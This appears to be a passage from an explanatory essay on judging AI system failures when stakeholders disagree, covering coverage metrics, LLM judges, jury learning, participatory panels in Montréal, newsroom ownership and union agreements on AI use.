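The report gives coverage separately from performance. If *A* is the set of criteria in scope and *w(a)* is the importance of criterion *a*, then

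$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_{a \in A,\ a\ \text{judged}} w(a)}{\sum_{a \in A} w(a)}$$

If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the experts judge only the first two, coverage is 80% whether the chatbot passed or failed them. In the measles example, coverage is 62%. Of the criteria covered, the chatbot passes 71% and fails 22%, and the remaining 7% are undecided.

Reporting coverage separately from the pass rate makes it harder for a company to present a narrow test as a broad one, but both figures can mislead. A criterion counts as covered after a single test question, even if the verdict is undecided. The pass rate ignores the criteria's weights, so failing to ask about vaccination counts the same as a minor fault. A health department should read the list of failed criteria as well as the percentages.

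The example also shows why experts might need to judge the answers themselves. One criterion requires advice that suits an airborne disease. The expert faults an answer partly because it doesn't recommend a mask, which isn't in the criterion. An LLM judge given only the criterion might settle for advice about ventilation. Under the method, experts also note any problem that no criterion covers, so they can improve the list. Hollek and colleagues have not yet published a test of whether OB-CAIE finds more failures than other methods.

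### Where to spend the experts' time

Automation can save experts a lot of time. *InclusionMed* graded eight answers to each of the 525 HealthBench Professional tasks, or 4,200 per model. If a doctor needed five minutes for each answer, grading one model would take 350 hours. With an LLM judge, a hospital could repeat the test after every update and have doctors grade only the answers that need their judgement.

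Experts can also use a small sample to correct a judge's overall results. Let *r* be the share of all answers the judge flags, *v* the share of bad answers it flags and *u* the share of good answers it flags. The estimated share of bad answers is

$$b = \frac{r-u}{v-u}$$

The lenient judge flagged 20% of bad answers and 2.2% of good ones. If it flags 6% of a new batch, about 21% of that batch is probably bad. But the 20% is based on only ten bad answers. If the judge actually flags 40% of bad answers, the estimate falls to 10%. Experts would therefore help more by finding and labelling bad answers than by confirming that ordinary ones are fine. The correction also doesn't show a hospital which of the unflagged answers are bad.

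Using several judges doesn't necessarily help. If three judges each get 20% of answers wrong independently, a majority vote will be wrong about 10% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, perhaps because they follow the same vague rubric, the vote will still be wrong 20% of the time. In Samiksha, all four LLM judges rated GPT-5's answers more highly than the native speakers did.

Experts can share mistakes too. If every doctor on a panel relies on the same outdated guideline, they will agree with one another, and an automated judge calibrated to match them will repeat their error thousands of times. Agreement measures such as kappa can't detect this. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether another equally qualified panel would set different standards. A second panel could show how much the standards depend on the choice of experts. In medicine, evaluators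 can sometimes also check advice against what happened to patients.

Experts could look for problems that the rubric misses by reading randomly chosen answers before seeing it and noting anything seriously wrong. If they read 50 answers and find no fault outside the rubric, such faults could still affect up to about 6% of answers. They would have to read about 300 without finding one to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%.

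## Who should decide when stakeholders disagree about a failure?

When forum members split 70 to 30 over whether to remove a comment, the forum still has to remove it or leave it up, so only one group's criterion for failure takes effect. Consulting stakeholders can inform that choice, but the people who can stop or change the system make the final decision.

Some readers will object that if failure depends on context, it is only a matter of opinion. A company whose product harms people could then say the product works by the company's own criterion.

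### Failures by any standard

People choose which answers count as right and how bad each error is. After that, a model's contextual risk is a question of fact, and a company can be wrong about it.

Many systems also fail by criteria that hardly anyone disputes. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) examined 283 reported cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a product sold as AI or data-driven caused harm because it did not work. Michigan's software wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases as unemployment benefit fraud. One of the people accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. An official who is strict about fraud and a claimant who depends on benefits can agree that these accusations were errors.

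In 2011 Idaho built a formula that limited how much assistance people with developmental and intellectual disabilities could receive. When people reported sudden cuts, the state called the formula a trade secret. The staff who reviewed appeals said they lacked the authority and expertise to question its results. The people affected had to sue to make the state disclose the formula, and they then learned that its developers had thrown out two-thirds of their records because of errors and data that made no sense.

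Some products can't work in any setting. Raji and colleagues give the example of software that is supposed to infer criminality from a person's face. There is no plausible link between the two, so the software would fail under any local criterion.

Raji and colleagues accept that stakeholders have different expectations, and they find no complete definition of a working product. Defining it by its intended use is inadequate because some intended uses are impossible. Defining it by the vendor's promises is also inadequate because the vendor may have promised too little to solve the problem. A definition based on stakeholders' expectations brings in ethical disputes that go well beyond performance.

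The cases come from a list compiled by journalism professionals, so they can't show how common such failures are. A harmful result may still serve somebody's purpose. Indiana's automated welfare system increased denials by 54%, which an official who only wanted to cut spending might call a success. "Any standard" therefore has to mean any standard that people would defend in public.

### Facts, costs and values

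A British case shows why it helps to separate the questions in dispute. The testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for candidates who had someone else sit their English test. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid, and the Home Office began cancelling visas. About 12,500 people appealed, and 3,600 won.

How often the software was wrong is a factual question. Experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 30%. If those are shares of the roughly 33,900 invalid results, they imply that between about 340 and 10,200 were mistaken. Independent listeners could have narrowed that range by checking a random sample of recordings.

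Even if everyone had agreed on the error rate, they could have disagreed about how many false accusations to accept for each cheat caught. Each side can state the number it would accept, using the method behind net benefit. People who agreed on that number could still disagree about whether a government should ever cancel a visa on evidence that the accused person can't examine. A more accurate model wouldn't settle that disagreement, because it is about values.

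When someone can check the recordings, doing so is a better way to settle the factual question than taking a vote, but it can't establish what a government owes to someone it has wrongly accused.

### Four answers

Developers of general-purpose models often look for one common standard. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 project in which Anthropic asked a sample of 1,000 US adults to vote on principles for a model or propose their own. Anthropic then included the principles with broad support in the model's rules. The best argument for a common standard is that it gives users the same protection everywhere and lets outsiders check a single set of rules. But Anthropic left out principles that divided the voters, such as those about whether to put the individual or the collective good first, so the process avoided the hardest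 disagreements. The voters also had no say in whether the company released the model.

Suresh and colleagues would instead give control over each use to the people closest to it, who know what harm looks like in their setting and are likely to suffer it. These people could refuse a system altogether. But it is hard to decide who they are. For example, a forum's moderation closely affects both its members and the people outside the forum who are attacked in its comments.

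An institution can also set minimum requirements and leave other choices to local people. For example, hospitals might share a rule that a model must not repeat known biases in assessing pain, and each hospital could add requirements for its own patients. Shared minimums protect people whom a local majority would outvote. Some minimums are already law. Raji and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading product claims without proving that the seller meant to deceive. A regulator can stop a product that falls below the minimum, but others must settle disagreements about products that meet it.

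The fourth answer is to give a separate verdict for each group. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) describes software that rates streets in Montréal on accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity. It predicts four scores for each of six groups of residents, plus four overall scores. Officials can see when a street suits one group but not another, which an average would hide. However, the city can build only one version of the street, so someone still has to choose which one.

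These answers work best together. A platform could ban threats everywhere, let each forum decide whether to allow diet advice, and publish error rates for each group the software affects. This would not settle cases where a forum's own members disagree about a comment.

### Choosing a jury

Jury learning makes the choice of whose judgement counts explicit. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, demonstrated it on 107,620 social media comments. Five people had rated each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), and the dataset recorded the background of all 17,280 annotators. The method has five steps:

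1. The software learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment. It uses the person's past ratings, the groups the person belongs to and the content of the comment.
2. Whoever runs the system decides who should fill the seats, for example six women and six men.
3. The software randomly picks annotators who fit that description.
4. It predicts each juror's rating and averages the ratings. An average of 1 or more counts as toxic. For tasks with yes-or-no labels, it takes a majority vote instead.
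5. It repeats the draw, 100 times in the study, and returns the verdict of the median jury. It also shows how many of the juries would have decided differently.

Suppose a comment mocks a particular group. The software predicts that jurors from that group would rate it 2.2 and that other jurors would rate it 0.5. If *n* of the 12 seats go to the group, the average is

$$v = \frac{2.2\,n + 0.5\,(12-n)}{12}$$

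| | 3 seats for the group | 4 seats for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the group's ratings | 6.6 | 8.8 |
| Sum of the other jurors' ratings | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Average | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| Verdict | Keep | Remove |

Changing one seat reverses the decision, although nobody has changed their mind. The software can search for the smallest such change, which Gordon and colleagues call a counterfactual jury. The rule for combining ratings also matters. Under a majority vote, the group would need seven seats to get the comment removed, because voting, unlike averaging, ignores how strongly jurors feel.

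The software's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction for everyone. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version that used people's groups but not their individual histories had an error of 0.81, so much of the improvement came from treating annotators as individuals.

Predictions for whole juries of ten were off by 0.27 on average. Both verdicts in the example are within 0.1 of the threshold, so the software could easily have got either one wrong. A moderator should take such a close result as a reason to ask real people.

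Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators, most of them from the chat platform Discord, to compose juries, and could analyse 16 of the juries. The moderators gave non-white jurors 2.9 times the share they had in the dataset, and non-binary jurors 31.5 times. On average, 13.6% of the juries' decisions differed from those of a standard classifier. Annotators had disagreed more about the comments whose verdicts changed (46.4% of pairs of ratings) than about the rest (37.2%).

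The moderators' choice of jurors may not explain all of the 13.6% of decisions that changed. Some may have changed because jury learning is a different model from the standard classifier and was also better at predicting the ratings of an ordinary mix of annotators. Comparing jury learning's decisions under the moderators' juries with its decisions under the dataset's own mix would better isolate the effect of the jurors. A changed decision also does not show that the forum's members would prefer the new one.

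Whoever runs the software chooses the jury and could leave out the people a comment attacks. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the jury's composition so that stakeholders can challenge it, and warn that a platform might use a jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. The annotators never see the new comment and can't withdraw the software, no matter how many jury seats they fill.

### What discussion changes

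Jury learning also leaves out deliberation. Its simulated jurors can't explain themselves, notice something they missed or persuade each other.

Mushkani's work in Montréal gives some idea of what discussion adds. Twelve residents in three groups rated images of 20 streets individually, then each group discussed the same images and recorded a group rating. During the discussions, people noticed different details and sometimes reinterpreted the criteria, and the group ratings were not simply averages of the individual ones.

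*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) brings together this study and another with 28 residents. People agreed more about some visible qualities than about social ones such as inclusivity. Structured discussion raised agreement on some criteria but left others contested. Both studies are small, and greater agreement isn't always an improvement, since people may give way to a confident speaker. The reasons people give can still show whether more evidence would settle a disagreement. If two residents disagree because one has seen a step that blocks wheelchairs, the city can check for the step. Disagreement about whether a police presence makes a street feel safe can't be settled with a better photograph.

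Mushkani found this last problem in a related project on generated images of public spaces. Prompts about safety could produce pictures with police or security guards, which some residents would find reassuring and others threatening. The project tuned an image generator on residents' preferences and then asked residents to compare its pictures with those of the original model:

| Residents' choice | Comparisons | Share |
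|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | 700 | 33.3% |
| Original model | 300 | 14.3% |
| Neutral | 1,100 | 52.4% |

A developer who dropped the neutral answers could report that residents preferred the tuned model 70% of the time. Neutral answers were more common when the pictures looked alike, the prompt was vague or the criterion depended on something the picture couldn't show. Mushkani would treat a high neutral rate as a reason to review the test or narrow the system's use.

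Mushkani proposes that cities keep a public record of which qualities have an agreed benchmark and which remain in dispute. Standing panels of participants would update the record and could recommend pausing a system or returning to an earlier version. Council committees would approve changes to what the system may be used for, and residents could start a review by complaining. The panels would have more influence than a focus group that meets once, but they could only make recommendations, so a city that adopted this plan would need to say who must act on them and how quickly.

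Scaling up can also make a small group's views look like a whole city's. The street-rating model predicted held-out ratings well (R² = 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit), and Mushkani applied it to 45,000 images. But those ratings came from 12 evaluators, so the resulting map extends their judgement and can't show whether other residents share it.

### Can participation work for general-purpose models?

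A street panel can meet in a room, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't consult every community that might use it. Suresh and colleagues largely accept this objection and describe a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how much communities can shape a model meant for almost any purpose.

They give two reasons why participation is limited. First, a few well-resourced organisations, mostly companies, control the data and computing power, and these companies have little incentive to share decisions. Second, people find it harder to participate when they aren't considering a specific use. A teacher may struggle to say whether "being respectful" matters more than "conveying clear intentions" for a language model in general, but can readily judge the risks of using a particular tutoring tool in class.

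Suresh and colleagues would therefore put most participation at two levels above the general-purpose model. At the first level, organisations in one field, such as healthcare, would share data, tests and rules. At the second, people in one place would decide whether and how to use a particular application.

One example is software that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients. Patient groups could pool recordings of different accents and dialects, improve a shared speech model and test it for the problems each community fears. Each hospital would then add its own checks or refuse the tool. If 50 hospitals each tested ten dialects, they would need 500 tests. Sharing the work would reduce this to ten, plus each hospital's checks on its own patients and rooms.

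This deals well with duplicated work but only partly with the developer's power. A hospital could stop using the tool, and the patient groups could withdraw their support, but neither could make the developer change the model. Suresh and colleagues hope that a developer would find it harder to ignore organisations acting together. They also acknowledge that a large shared body could become another centre of power, and that responsibility for failures would be harder to assign. Their case studies are hypothetical, so they don't show whether such bodies would work.

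### Who gets invited, and what they can change

Sloane, Moss and colleagues argue in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022) that taking part in a project doesn't necessarily give people power over it. As Suresh and colleagues summarise the paper, people may participate through work, as when a company trains a model on their data without consent or payment. They may be consulted, for instance in a single focus group. Or they may take part as a matter of justice, through a lasting relationship in which the community helps decide whether to build the model.

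People also can't influence a project if they are never invited to take part. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, reviewed 37 AI projects that involved participants and interviewed five researchers. Projects mostly recruited a system's users or the people who created and labelled its data. Researchers usually contacted participants first, often through organisations or people they already knew. Some projects left out people who were hard to reach, such as the patients affected by a tool for health workers. One interviewee regretted excluding a group, but said the approvals needed to include it could have added years to the study.

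Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, found a similar pattern in interviews with 18 people who organise participation. These organisers typically prioritised intended users and relied heavily on existing relationships. One organiser said, "We're nowhere near having patients participate in algorithm development." Another questioned whether someone who only consumes a product needs to be included.

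A panel can have a balanced mix of ages, genders and races and still include no one the system might harm. For example, a panel of bank staff reviewing a lending model could be as diverse as their city but include no one who has been refused a loan.

In some of the Global South projects that Cooper and Zafiroglu studied, participants could decide whether a model was better than the existing system and ready for use. One organiser said this challenged the idea that a model has to be perfect, because local people could accept one that was good enough. But both studies interviewed organisers rather than participants, and the participants might describe their influence differently.

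### Would ownership settle it?

Owning a model would give people more control than advising its developer. Tseng, Young and colleagues (2025) explored this idea in *Ownership, Not Just Happy Talk*, interviewing 20 people in US journalism, including reporters, editors, union organisers and executives. They showed each person an invitation to join a fictional alliance of newsrooms that would build its own language model. One interviewee liked the prospect of offering journalists "an ownership stake in the work that you're producing".

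Ownership would not remove disagreements about failure. Interviewees asked what would happen if one newsroom wanted to use the model in a way that another strongly opposed, and whether larger organisations should have more votes than smaller ones or each should have one. The allocation of votes could determine the result, as it could with a simulated jury. In an alliance of one newsroom with 600 journalists and nine with 20 each, the small newsrooms would hold 90% of the votes if each newsroom had one. If each journalist had one, the large newsroom would hold 77% and could decide everything alone.

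Members would also face outside pressure. One interviewee doubted that an alliance could match what OpenAI would pay for the same articles, and thought a newsroom might have to take OpenAI's offer. Another warned that joining could set workers against each other if the alliance's terms conflicted with union negotiations. The researchers had planned to build a working demonstration, but decided that they first needed to understand these problems. The study therefore identifies issues an alliance would have to resolve, but doesn't test whether it would give journalists a better model.

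A cheaper option is to control how journalists use a model that someone else owns. The Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign's *Flipping the Script on AI in Newsrooms* (2026) reports on an April 2026 workshop of about 40 journalists, researchers, technologists and organisers. Participants discussed LibreChat, an open-source chatbot interface that a newsroom can connect to its own archive, as a more practical step than building a model. LibreChat would let newsrooms share tools and instructions, but the company behind the underlying model could still change the model.

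The president of the NewsGuild, a media workers' union, told the workshop that the union had secured terms on AI in 67 collective agreements. Some allow AI to assist journalists but not to produce original work. If a publisher breaks such a term, the union can challenge that use of AI, even if the model scores high on every accuracy measure and no journalist owns a share of it. The number of agreements doesn't show how often the union has stopped a prohibited use. Readers may be misled by an article that AI helped to write, but they are not a party to these agreements and would have to rely on the newsroom, the union or the law to act for them.
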